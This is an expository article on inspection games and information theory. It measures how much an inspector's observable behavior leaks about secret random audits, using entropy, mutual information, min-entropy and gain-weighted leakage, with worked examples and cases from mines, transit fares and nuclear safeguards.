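# Measuring how much an inspector's visible behavior reveals about secret audit choices

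## Random audits, visible traces and the inspectee's decision

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties with opposed interests. The inspector must verify that the inspectee follows certain rules, and the inspectee can gain by breaking them if nobody checks. Researchers have applied the model to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. In all of these, the inspector can check only some of the time, so it audits at random and keeps its choices secret, hoping that the chance of an audit will keep the inspectee honest.

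Inspectors can rarely keep their audit choices completely secret. They travel to the site, draw up staff rosters and have habits, so an inspectee that watches them can comply when an audit looks likely and violate when it does not. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, can measure in bits how much this visible behavior reveals. How much the information helps would-be violators also depends on what they gain from a violation and what they lose if an audit catches them.

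### Why inspectors randomize

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) traces the field to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of how to verify treaties. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written at the RAND Corporation, studies an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products of an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

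The simplest version of the game has one round and two choices on each side. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the inspectee 2 for an unchecked violation, −1 for a violation that the inspector catches and 0 for complying. The inspector loses 2 from an unchecked violation, gains 1 by catching one and loses 1 by checking a compliant inspectee. If the inspector always checks, the inspectee complies, so the inspector does better by not checking. But then the inspectee violates, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone) therefore has both sides randomizing. With these payoffs, the inspector checks two times in three and the inspectee violates one time in four.

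To find out what deters a violation, the inspectee's payoffs are enough. Let a violation earn 1 if no audit falls on it and cost L if one does, and let compliance earn 0. If the probability of an audit is q, the expected gain from violating is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L).

The inspectee's expected gain from violating is positive exactly when the audit probability q is below the deterrence threshold, 1/(1 + L), where L is the penalty as a multiple of the gain from an undetected violation. Deterrence therefore requires an audit half the time if the penalty equals the gain (L = 1), one time in six if it is five times the gain, and one time in a hundred if it is 99 times the gain. Avenhaus states the same condition as an upper limit on the probability that a violation goes undetected.

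The formula assumes that an audit always finds the violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider audits that find it with probability λ, and the threshold audit rate then rises to 1/(λ(1 + L)). For L = 5, if audits miss one violation in five, the threshold rises from about 0.167 to about 0.208.

In the one-round equilibrium the inspectee still violates some of the time, because an inspector who faced a fully compliant inspectee would stop paying for audits. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) lets the inspector announce its audit probability in advance, while the inspectee, having promised to comply, cannot openly threaten to break its word. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) considers it well suited to inspection problems. *Recursive Inspection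 Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes how the inspector can commit by using a roulette wheel with verifiable odds. The inspector commits to the threshold probability, at which the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating, and the inspectee complies. The inspector could break the tie by auditing slightly more often.

An inspector who can commit to an audit rate has no reason to hide it, but must hide the result of each random draw. Most models assume the inspector can do this. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) argue that an adversary may learn part of the draw by watching in real time or through an inside source.

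Munich's public transport may be an example of this. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare but pays the fine if caught, so the threshold audit rate is the fare divided by the fine. Avenhaus notes that Munich's actual rate of ticket checks was close to that figure. The model also predicts that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests, without measuring it, that one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognize the inspectors before a check begins. A second suggested reason is that passengers differ widely in how often, when and how long they ride. If the first explanation is right, Munich checked tickets often enough, but its inspectors were too easy to recognize.

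### Draws, traces and channels

The audit draw, written X, is the inspector's secret random choice of whether, when or where to audit. A trace, written Y, is anything the inspectee can observe before it must act that may depend on the draw. A phone call from the front gate is a trace if the people inside still have time to change what they are doing, but a list of last month's audits is not a trace of those audits if it is published after the inspectee has made its choice.

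The audit draw X and the visible trace Y are linked by a channel, a table of the probabilities P(Y|X) of each trace given each draw. The term comes from communication engineering, and researchers in quantitative information flow, a field that measures leaks from computer systems, use it in the same way. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) models a system as a channel that takes a secret input and produces an observable output. For an inspector, the input is the draw and the output is the visible trace.

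Before it sees a trace, the inspectee has a prior, its probability that an audit is coming. If the inspector has announced the audit rate, the prior equals that rate. After seeing the trace, the inspectee has a posterior, which is the same probability updated on the trace. It bases its decision only on the posterior and violates when that is below the deterrence threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is on average. For a draw whose outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

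H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a draw that picks one of five weekdays with equal chances has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. A yes-or-no audit draw with an audit rate of 0.2 has 0.72 bits, less than the coin because "no audit" is usually a safe guess. A fixed schedule that everybody knows has none.

High entropy does not imply strong deterrence. An audit rate of 0.8 deters far more than a rate of 0.2, but both have the same entropy because swapping the labels "audit" and "no audit" doesn't change the result of the formula.

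### Where traces come from

The crudest traces come from travel and staffing, because an inspector has to get to the site and people can see the inspector arrive. Bobbie Pauley, a former miner and dispatcher at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, described how this worked there at a criminal trial (Insurance Journal, 2015). A guard called as soon as a federal inspector arrived on the property, Pauley paged the miners underground, and the crews would "make sure you were running legal". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, employees at the Dorchester mine in Virginia used an underground texting system for the same purpose in the first half of 2015, and also sent warnings about state inspectors and the company's own auditors. The operator pleaded guilty and paid $260,538. US law forbids such warnings because, as a U.S. Department of Labor official explained,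 they let a mine's employees alter conditions before the inspector sees them.

In both mines, the warning went out after the draw. It was still useful because it reached the crews before the inspector did. The absence of a warning was useful too, since a crew that trusts the guard can assume that no inspector is coming during any hour without one.

Inspectees sometimes receive official warning of an inspection. The IAEA, the international agency that checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, treats randomness and surprise as separate properties. Its safeguards glossary defines a "random inspection" as one on a randomly chosen date, a "short notice inspection" as one with less warning than the usual rules require, and a third kind that combines the two. Under its standard agreements, the agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle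 plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although it may carry out a portion of them unannounced. An inspectee given a week's notice has a week to prepare, even if the date was chosen at random.

Delay is a less obvious trace. Suppose a permit office answers most builders within a day but takes three days when it has picked the builder for a site visit, because a second employee has to handle the file. A builder who is still waiting on the second day can infer that a visit is more likely, even though the office has sent no message.

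The time since the last visit becomes a trace whenever a quota or a habit ties one audit to the next. Dresher's model, as Ferguson and Melolidakis describe it in *On the Inspection Game*, assumes that the inspectee knows how many inspections the inspector can make and learns of each one as it happens. Real rules can create the same situation. The IAEA may make no more than one routine inspection a year at sites with small amounts of nuclear material, so once it is over, the operator can expect no other routine visit that year. With a maximum interval between visits, as in nursing-home schedules, the chance of a visit instead rises as the deadline approaches.

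Under an audit quota, the inspectee can learn when violations are safe. Suppose an inspector audits exactly once in every block of five weeks, in a week chosen uniformly at random, and let L = 5, so the threshold for compliance is 1/6. The average audit rate is 0.2, which is above the threshold. Until the audit happens, its probability in the coming week rises from 1/5 to 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and finally 1, so the inspectee complies. After the audit, violations are safe for the rest of the block. Four, three, two, one or no weeks remain, with equal probability, so the inspectee can commit an average of two safe violations per block, or 0.4 per week.

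The inspector can do better by waiting. The optimal plan that von Stengel derives for a single inspection gives every period the same probability except the last, which gets 1 + L times as much. In the five-week case, the chance of inspection is 0.1 in each of the first four weeks and 0.6 in the fifth. The average number of free weeks falls from two to one. The plan works only because a caught violation ends the game in von Stengel's model, so an early violator risks both the penalty and the loss of any free weeks that might have followed. Without that assumption, a 0.1 chance of an audit in the first week would not deter an inspectee whose threshold is 1/6. Even with it, the inspectee complies only until the inspection has been used, then violates in every remaining period.

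If one team covers several sites, seeing it at one site changes the odds that the others are being inspected. Xu and colleagues give an example with four targets and enough guards for two. The defender protects targets 1 and 2 together two-thirds of the time, and targets 3 and 4 the rest. Anyone who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are unguarded, without having gone near them.

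### A worked example

Suppose an inspector audits a site in any given period with probability 0.2. The inspectee gains 1 from a violation that escapes audit, loses 5 from one that is audited, and earns 0 by complying. A violation has a negative expected payoff when the audit probability is above 1/6, or about 0.167. An inspectee that knows only the 0.2 probability expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 from a violation, so it complies.

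Now add a trace. Before each period the inspectee can see whether some sign appears, perhaps an unfamiliar car outside the local hotel. The sign appears with probability 0.6 if an audit is coming and with probability 0.1 if none is. The gap of 0.5 between those two figures is the total variation distance between the traces with and without an audit. Multiplying each row of the channel by the probability of its draw gives the chance of every combination:

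| | Sign | No sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| No audit | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Bayes' rule turns these figures into posteriors. It divides the probability that an audit and the trace occur together by the probability of the trace:

P(audit | sign) = 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.20 = 0.6

P(audit | no sign) = 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.80 = 0.1

A sign raises the probability of an audit from 0.2 to 0.6, and its absence lowers it to 0.1, which is below the threshold needed to deter a violation. After a sign, a violation would bring an expected 0.4 − 0.6 × 5 = −2.6, so the inspectee complies. After no sign, it would bring 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the inspectee violates. The inspectee therefore violates in 80% of periods and earns an average of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 per period. If it could foresee every audit, it would earn 0.8, so this rather unreliable sign is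 worth 40% as much as perfect foresight.

The inspector's records would understate the violation rate. The inspector audits in 20 of every 100 periods, and in 12 of those the sign has appeared and the inspectee is complying. Only the other 8 audits, or 40%, find a violation, although the inspectee violates in 80% of all periods.

With a heavier penalty, the inspectee could not profit from the same sign, even though it would reveal just as much about the draw. If L were 10, the threshold would be 1/11, or about 0.091, so a posterior of 0.1 would still deter the inspectee.

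### Fresh draws, reused secrets and leaky sources

Over many periods, the harm depends on what the trace is evidence of. In the worked example, the inspector makes an independent draw each week, so a sign is evidence only about that week's audit. When the week ends, the inspectee's probability returns to 0.2, and a record of past signs would not improve its next guess. Its gains still add up to about 17 over 52 weeks.

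Evidence accumulates when the inspector draws once and keeps reusing the result. Suppose it picks one weekday in January, each with probability 0.2, and audits on that day all year. It checks records remotely and sends out penalties only in December, so the inspectee sees only signs. On each Tuesday a sign appears with probability 0.6 if Tuesday is the audit day and 0.1 if it is not, independently from week to week. Every Tuesday gives evidence about the same secret, and each week's posterior is the next week's prior, so a patient inspectee will usually know the day by spring. Two Tuesdays with a sign raise the probability that Tuesday is the audit day from 0.2 to 0.9, while two without one lower it to about 0.05.

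The leak can also come from the source of randomness used for the draws. Many inspectors would leave the draws to a computer program, which uses a short starting number, the seed, to generate a long series of random-looking outcomes. If the seed has only 16 bits, the program can produce at most 65,536 different schedules. An inspectee that knows the program can generate them all and discard every schedule that disagrees with the audits it has already had. At an audit rate of 0.2, a few dozen periods will usually leave a single candidate, and the inspectee can then predict each audit without seeing any sign of the inspector. A slight bias in the generator is a weaker leak of the same kind, since it shifts the odds of all future draws at once. With a flawed generator, the record of past audits is itself a trace, although it would be useless for predicting independent draws.

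## Mutual information: the average number of bits that escape

In the worked example, the sign was worth 0.32 per period to the inspectee, but that figure depends on the payoffs. Mutual information leaves them out. It measures how far the trace reduces the inspectee's uncertainty about the audit draw, on average and in bits:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of the draw before the inspectee sees anything. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the average entropy that remains after the inspectee sees a trace. It equals the entropy of the posterior that each trace produces, weighted by how often that trace occurs and summed over all traces.

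### The worked example in bits

At an audit rate of 0.2, the draw starts with an entropy H(X) of 0.722 bits. A sign raises the audit probability to 0.6, and a yes-or-no draw with that probability has an entropy of 0.971 bits. No sign lowers it to 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits. The sign appears in 20% of periods, so

H(X|Y) = 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.569 bits,

and the leak is 0.722 − 0.569, or about 0.153 bits per period.

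Seeing the sign makes the inspectee less certain. It was fairly confident that no audit was coming, and now the odds are close to even. This can happen because mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty over everything the inspectee might see, so a particular sign can still increase uncertainty.

The 0.153 bits can be divided according to how far each trace moves the inspectee's beliefs. The usual measure of this shift is relative entropy, the average of log₂(posterior/prior) under the posterior, which is 0.551 bits after a sign and 0.053 bits after no sign. Weighted by how often each trace occurs, these values contribute 0.110 and 0.042 bits. Periods with a sign therefore account for 72% of the leak, but the inspectee complies in those periods, as it would have with no information. All of its profit comes from periods without a sign, which account for the other 28%.

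The leak can't be negative, and it is zero only if the trace is independent of the draw. It can't exceed H(X), which it reaches when the trace fully reveals the draw. Here the sign leaks about 21% of the 0.722 bits available, although it gives the inspectee 40% of the benefit of perfect foresight. The leak also depends on the audit rate. If the inspector audited half the time, the same sign would leak 0.214 bits.

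Mutual information also measures how much seeing the sign improves a forecast. Suppose a forecaster must state the probability of an audit each period and is scored by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who knows only the audit rate has an average loss of 0.722 bits, and one who also sees the sign averages 0.569. *On Experiments* (2025) derives mutual information as the drop in expected log loss that an observation brings.

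### Blurring a trace

Inspectees often learn of traces second-hand. Suppose the inspectee in the example can't watch the hotel and relies on a cleaner, who notices the unfamiliar car only half the time and never reports one that isn't there. The cleaner then reports a car with probability 0.3 before an audit and 0.05 otherwise, and the leak falls from 0.153 to about 0.064 bits. With no report, the audit probability is 0.156, just under the threshold of 1/6, so the inspectee still violates in those periods. However, its average gain drops from 0.32 to 0.06.

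This is a case of the data-processing inequality. If Z is a processed version of the trace Y, and depends on the draw X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Under the data processing inequality, blurring a trace, rounding it, summarizing it or passing it through an unreliable witness can't increase the leak. A monthly total of an inspector's travel expenses leaks no more than the daily receipts behind it. Likewise, however much computing the inspectee applies to a record of signs, the result contains no more information about the draw than the record did. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, apply the inequality to the final guess, which is itself a processed trace.

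The condition about Z is easy to break in practice. If the cleaner also overhears the inspector on the phone, the reports depend on the draw through the phone call as well as the car, so they may leak more than the car does.

Blurring may also fail to reduce the leak. If the color of the car has no connection with the draw, hiding it leaves every posterior unchanged. *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of lecture slides by Gaboardi and Stoughton, includes an example in which two outputs produce the same posterior, so an adversary loses no information when they are merged. To reduce the leak, an inspector has to blur the differences that change the posterior, such as whether there is a car at all.

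### From bits to wrong guesses

An inspector would like to know how well an inspectee can predict audits, given the number of bits that leak. Fano's inequality gives a partial answer. Let Pe be the probability that the inspectee guesses the draw wrongly after seeing the trace, and let M be the number of values the draw can take. Then

H(X|Y) ≤ h(Pe) + Pe log₂(M − 1),

where h(Pe) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Pe. The reasoning is short. Someone who wanted to clear up all the inspectee's remaining uncertainty could first say whether its guess was right, which takes h(Pe) bits at most. If the guess was wrong, they would then have to say which of the other M − 1 values was the true one, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits more. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) gives the right-hand side as the exact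 maximum of the conditional entropy for a given error rate, so no general formula in these terms can do better.

For a yes-or-no audit draw, M is 2 and the last term disappears. In the worked example, h(Pe) must be at least 0.569, so the inspectee guesses wrongly at least 13.4% of the time. Its best strategy is to guess "audit" after a sign and "no audit" otherwise, which is wrong 16% of the time. Without the sign, it would always guess "no audit" and be wrong 20% of the time.

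Scarlett and Cevher give a simpler version for a draw whose M values are equally likely. With the data-processing inequality, it becomes

Pe ≥ 1 − (I(X;Y) + 1) / log₂ M.

The simplified version is much weaker when M is small. For an audit on one of five weekdays, with no leak, it gives a lower bound of 57% on the error rate, while the full version gives 80%, which is exactly how often a blind guess is wrong. For a yes-or-no draw, the simplified version is useless because its right-hand side is never above zero.

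Even where the bound is close, it limits only the average error over all traces, so the inspectee may be almost sure of the draw after one particular trace. The bound is also a poor guide to profit. In the worked example, the sign improves the inspectee's guesses only from 80% to 84% correct, but it takes the site from no violations to violations in 80% of periods. The inspectee would have guessed "no audit" most of the time anyway, but it could profit from a violation only once the probability of an audit fell below the threshold.

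### The bettor whose gains compound

In one setting, mutual information is exactly what a leak is worth. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of games, with some errors, before the bookmakers close. A gambler who stakes everything on each tip maximizes expected wealth but will eventually go broke. Kelly's gambler instead maximizes the long-run growth rate of capital by splitting the stakes in proportion to the posterior probabilities. The wire then raises the growth rate by exactly I(X;Y) bits per bet, where one bit of growth means the capital doubles.

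This carries over to inspections only if the inspectee has resources it can spread over sites and reinvest. Suppose a smuggler keeps contraband at two depots, and in each round the inspector audits exactly one, the north depot with probability 0.2 and the south depot with probability 0.8. The inspector seizes everything at the audited depot. Goods at the other depot sell for 1.25 times their cost if it is the north one and 5 times if it is the south one, and the smuggler puts the proceeds into new stock. These multiples just offset the risks. With no trace, the best split is 80% north and 20% south, and the smuggler ends every round with what it had at the start.

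Now let the familiar sign appear with probability 0.6 before an audit in the north and 0.1 before one in the south. After a sign, the smuggler moves 60% of its stock to the south depot. After no sign, it keeps 90% in the north. Its stock then changes as follows:

| | Audit in the north | Audit in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Triples (12% of rounds) | Halves (8% of rounds) |
| No sign | Halves (8% of rounds) | Grows by 12.5% (72% of rounds) |

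The average growth in bits is

0.12 log₂ 3 + 0.16 log₂ 0.5 + 0.72 log₂ 1.125 = 0.153,

the same figure as the leak. Since 2 to the power 0.153 is about 1.11, the sign adds about 11% growth per round. Over 52 rounds, that compounds to roughly 240 times the original stock.

The match holds for other numbers too. Each round multiplies the stock by the share at the surviving depot times the selling multiple there, and taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The shares add at best −H(X|Y) to this sum with the trace and −H(X) without it, and the difference is the mutual information. The multiples add the same amount in both cases, so they cancel, and Kelly found that side information is worth the same whether or not the odds are fair, provided the track takes no cut.

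Kelly's theory applies only if the gambler can reinvest profits and vary the amounts staked on different outcomes. Kelly also described a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and may not reinvest the winnings, and who should therefore maximize the expected gain on each bet. The inspectee in the worked example is in the same position because its violation has a fixed size. The sign is therefore worth 0.32 per period to the inspectee, and the 0.153 figure does not measure that value.

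Reinvestment alone isn't enough either. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, prove that the extra growth equals the information in a horse race, where every stake but one is lost. In a general market, where several investments can pay at once, the information is only an upper limit. (For rounds that depend on one another, they replace mutual information with a relative of it called directed information.)

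An inspectee's growth can fall far short of the bits leaked. Suppose the inspectee in the worked example has some capital and chooses what share to risk on violations. Each unit risked earns 1 if no audit comes and loses 5 if one does. The inspectee can keep the rest safe by complying, which the smuggler could not do. To maximize growth, it risks 8% of its capital when it sees no sign and nothing when it sees one. Its capital then grows by about 0.021 bits, or 1.5%, per round. The sign leaks 0.153 bits, but this inspectee can turn only about a seventh of that into growth.

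Economists have objected to treating growth as everyone's goal. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) recounts Paul Samuelson's argument that no single betting strategy can suit people with different attitudes to risk, and notes that the growth-maximizing strategy's advantage appears only over many bets. *Jarzynski-type equalities in gambling* (Hirono and Hidaka, 2018) calls that strategy very risky in the short term. The smuggler above loses half its stock in 16% of rounds, which many people would find hard to bear. A cautious smuggler would move less stock and grow more slowly.

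Arcos and colleagues also consider a bookmaker with its own information. The gambler's long-run growth rate is then the bookmaker's remaining uncertainty minus the gambler's. If the smuggler's buyers can also see the car outside the hotel and adjust their prices, the sign is worth nothing to the smuggler, although it leaks as many bits as before.

### Smith's objection

By the late 2000s, researchers who measured leaks from computer programs had largely settled on mutual information. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), objected that it gives poor security guarantees. He was concerned with an attacker who gets one guess at a secret, and he based his objection on two short programs. Both take a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely. The first prints the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise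 prints 1. The second always prints the last k + 1 bits. The first leaks about k + 0.169 bits and the second k + 1, so by mutual information the second is slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the output of the second has only a 1 in 2^(7k−1) chance of guessing the rest.

The programs translate directly into audit schedules. Let k be 13, which makes the secret 104 bits long, and let an inspector toss a fair coin for each week of the next two years to decide whether to audit. There are two ways in which the inspector's office might leak the result:

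- The first office closes early if the last three weeks happen to contain no audits, and a clerk then emails the complete schedule to everyone concerned, including the inspectee. This happens one time in eight. Otherwise no email goes out, and the inspectee learns only that there is at least one audit in those three weeks.
- The second office always publishes the schedule for the last 14 weeks and keeps the other 90 secret.

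In the first case, the inspectee has no uncertainty left if the email arrives. If it doesn't, seven-eighths of the 2^104 possible schedules remain, or 103.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 7/8 × 103.81 = 90.83 bits, so the office has leaked 13.17 of the original 104 bits. The second office leaves 90 bits and leaks 14.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Average leak | 13.17 bits | 14 bits |
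| Chance of guessing the whole schedule | About 1 in 8 | 1 in 2^90 |
| Average number of safe violations | 6.7 | 7 |

Fano's inequality doesn't distinguish between the two offices. Smith's version gives a lower bound of about 86% on the chance of a wrong guess in both cases. This is nearly exact for the first office, where the true figure is 87.5%, but far too low for the second, where a guess at the whole schedule is almost certain to be wrong. Smith points out that the first program also shows that the inequality can't be substantially improved in general.

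Entropy can mislead here because it averages over all the possible values, while a guesser needs only the likeliest one. Gaboardi and Stoughton give an example with ten possible values and an entropy of about 2.44 bits. One of the values has a probability of 0.5, so a guesser who picks it is right half the time, well above the maximum of 2 to the power −2.44, or 0.18, that one might expect from the entropy. Smith proposed a different measure, min-entropy leakage, which starts from the chance of a correct guess.

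How much this matters to an inspector depends on what the inspectee needs to know. Some schemes fail if the inspectee gets a single week wrong, such as a hidden production line that it must dismantle before every audit. With such an inspectee, the first office's leak is a serious danger and the second's is almost none, so mutual information ranks them in the wrong order. The inspectee also knows when it has the full schedule, so it can build the line only then. Smith similarly notes that if a wrong guess would set off an alert, it helps attackers to know when their information is complete.

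An inspectee that violates one week at a time, however, gains 1 from violating in each week it knows is free. With the payoffs of the worked example, it won't risk a violation in a week with a 50% chance of an audit. The first office's email reveals 53.5 free weeks on average but arrives only one time in eight, so it allows an average of 6.7 safe violations per two-year schedule. The second office reveals an average of 7 free weeks per schedule. The two leaks are worth almost the same to this inspectee, and mutual information ranks them correctly.

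Smith's example is therefore evidence against using mutual information to bound the success of a single all-or-nothing guess. The average may still be the right measure when the inspectee collects its gains piece by piece. Mutual information is also easier to track over many rounds, because its chain rule lets an inspector add up the leaks from successive traces.

A stronger argument for mutual information applies to a pure forecaster. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) asked how to measure the improvement in prediction that a trace brings. They required only that transforming the secret, while keeping everything about it that bears on the trace, must not make the trace look more useful. If the secret has three or more possible values, mutual information is the only measure that satisfies this condition, apart from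 a change of units.

The theorem fails for a variable with only two values, where many other measures also meet the condition. A yes-or-no audit draw is such a variable, so the theorem doesn't single out mutual information for the worked example. The condition also implies that swapping the labels "audit" and "no audit" doesn't change the value of a trace. A forecaster can accept that, but an inspectee wouldn't, because it gains 1 in one case and loses 5 in the other.

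A leak of zero bits is safe against every kind of inspectee, because the posterior equals the prior whatever trace appears. When the leak is small but not zero, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound, based on the number of bits, on how much an inspectee with bounded payoffs can gain.

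## Min-entropy leakage and leakage weighted by the inspectee's gains

Smith's alternative to mutual information starts from an inspectee that gets a single guess at the audit draw. The vulnerability of the draw is the chance that this guess is right. With no trace to go on, the inspectee should name the likeliest value, so the prior vulnerability is

V(X) = max P(x).

With a trace, it names whichever value has the highest posterior. The posterior vulnerability is its average chance of success over all traces y:

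V(X|Y) = Σ P(y) max P(x|y).

Min-entropy leakage is log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)]. One bit of leakage doubles the chance of a correct guess, and ten bits multiply it by 1,024.

In the worked example, the sign raises the inspectee's chance of a correct guess from 80% to 84%. The min-entropy leakage is therefore log₂(0.84/0.80), or about 0.070 bits, which is less than half the mutual information of 0.153 bits.

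The two measures differ even when the trace reveals everything. Perfect foresight would raise the vulnerability from 0.8 to 1, a min-entropy leakage of 0.322 bits, but the mutual information would be the full 0.722 bits. Kawamoto and Given-Wilson (2015), in *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems*, give an example in which two programs each hold a secret bit and output either that bit or its opposite. Whether a program pauses first depends on which it outputs, so an observer who notices the pauses can work out both secrets. The four possible pairs of bits have probabilities of 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. The mutual information is 1.926 bits, but the min-entropy leakage is only 1.515 bits because a guesser with no trace would already be right 35% of the time.

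### When the best guess never changes

Suppose the sign appears with probability 0.3 before an audit, instead of 0.6, and still with probability 0.1 otherwise. Seeing the sign now raises the probability of an audit from 0.2 to 0.43, and not seeing it lowers the probability to 0.163. Since both figures are below one half, the inspectee's best guess is "no audit" in either case. That guess is right 80% of the time, the same as without observing the inspector, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

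The mutual information, however, is about 0.033 bits, and the inspectee can use this information. Its posterior after no sign is 0.163, just below the deterrence threshold of 1/6, so it violates in every period without a sign. This earns it only 0.02 per period, but a site that used to comply in every period now violates in 86% of them.

The table shows how the measures change as the sign becomes less reliable. The chance of a sign without an audit is 0.1 throughout.

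| Chance of a sign before an audit | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Inspectee's gain per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.153 | 0.070 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.065 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

Min-entropy leakage is zero once the chance of a sign before an audit drops to 0.4, but the inspectee still profits from the sign until that chance drops to 0.28. Mutual information doesn't identify where the profit ends either, since a sign that leaks 0.020 bits is useless to this inspectee.

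Rare events often produce zero leakage of this kind. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, describes a cancer test for a population in which one person in 125 has the disease. The test detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 7% of healthy people. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which most doctors would consider informative, but "no cancer" is still the best guess, so the min-entropy leakage is zero.

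Audits are also often rare, because a heavy penalty lets an inspector deter violations with few of them. Suppose the penalty is 99 times the gain, so that the threshold is 1%, and the inspector audits 2% of the time. The original sign, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, raises the audit probability to 11%, so the best guess is still that there is no audit. When the sign is absent, which happens in 89% of periods, the probability falls to 0.9%, below the threshold, and the inspectee violates. An inspector who relied on min-entropy leakage would conclude that the sign was harmless.

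### Putting the inspectee's payoffs in

The trouble is that the inspectee doesn't earn anything by guessing correctly. It earns something by violating when no audit comes. In 2012, Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith generalized vulnerability to cover such cases. They replaced the guess with an action w and introduced a gain function g(w, x), a table of what each action earns under each value of the secret. The prior g-vulnerability is the best expected gain without the trace:

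V_g(X) = max Σ P(x) g(w, x),

where the maximum is over actions. The posterior g-vulnerability, V_g(X|Y), applies the same formula to each posterior and averages the results over traces. G-leakage is the increase from the first to the second.

A gain function that assigns 1 to a correct guess and 0 to a wrong one gives ordinary vulnerability. Other gain functions can describe someone who has several tries, needs only part of the secret or is penalized for a mistake. For the cancer test, Alvim and colleagues chose a gain function in which a correct "cancer" counts 124 times as much as a correct "no cancer". This makes the two guesses equally good before the test, and the test leaks 0.87 bits instead of zero.

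The inspectee in the worked example has this gain function:

| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Violate | −5 | 1 |
| Comply | 0 | 0 |

Without the sign, the inspectee complies, so the prior g-vulnerability is 0. The posterior g-vulnerability is 0.32, the inspectee's average gain per period when it can see the sign. With a penalty of 10, the sign would never lead the inspectee to violate, and the g-leakage would be 0.

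Payoffs matter even more when the inspectee has several ways to violate. Suppose the inspector audits on one randomly chosen weekday each week, and the inspectee can commit one violation a week on a day of its choice. Before the week starts, the inspectee learns of one day on which the inspector has another appointment. That day is equally likely to be any of the four without an audit. The chance of guessing the audit day rises from 1/5 to 1/4, so the leak is 0.322 bits by either measure, out of a possible 2.32. But the inspectee needs to know only one day without an audit. Without the tip, a violation on any day has an expected gain of −0.2, so it complies. With the tip, it violates during the appointment and gains 1, the most it could gain even if it knew the whole schedule.

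Inspectors seldom know an inspectee's payoffs this precisely, but they can still compare some traces without them. Alvim and colleagues cite a theorem that one trace never leaks more than another, whatever the prior and gain function, exactly when it is a blurred version of the other. The sign with a probability of 0.3 before an audit is a blurred version of the original sign, because an unreliable witness who reported 46% of the cars that were there, and imagined one on 6% of the occasions when there was none, would produce the same probabilities. The weaker sign therefore can't be worth more than the original to anyone. In Smith's example of the two offices, neither leak is a blurred version of the other, so each reveals more than the other to some inspectees. An inspector who wants a single number can use min-capacity, which is an upper bound on the leak for every prior.

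### Differences and ratios

The increase in g-vulnerability has two definitions. The 2012 definition is multiplicative, like min-entropy leakage, and takes the logarithm of the ratio V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X). Alvim and colleagues later developed an additive version, the difference V_g(X|Y) − V_g(X). For a given prior and gain function, both versions rank traces in the same order as long as the prior g-vulnerability is positive.

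In the worked example, the inspectee's expected gain before observing the inspector is zero, so the ratio 0.32/0 is undefined. The multiplicative version is likewise undefined whenever compliance earns nothing and the inspector succeeds in deterring violations, which is the situation the inspector wants to preserve.

Changing the zero point of the payoffs gives a ratio, but its value depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Suppose the inspectee also counts its ordinary profit of 5 per period, which it earns whether it violates or not. The sign then raises its best expected gain from 5 to 5.32, a multiplicative leak of 0.090 bits. With an ordinary profit of 100, the leak would be 0.005 bits, although the sign would still raise the gain by 0.32 and the temptation to violate would be the same.

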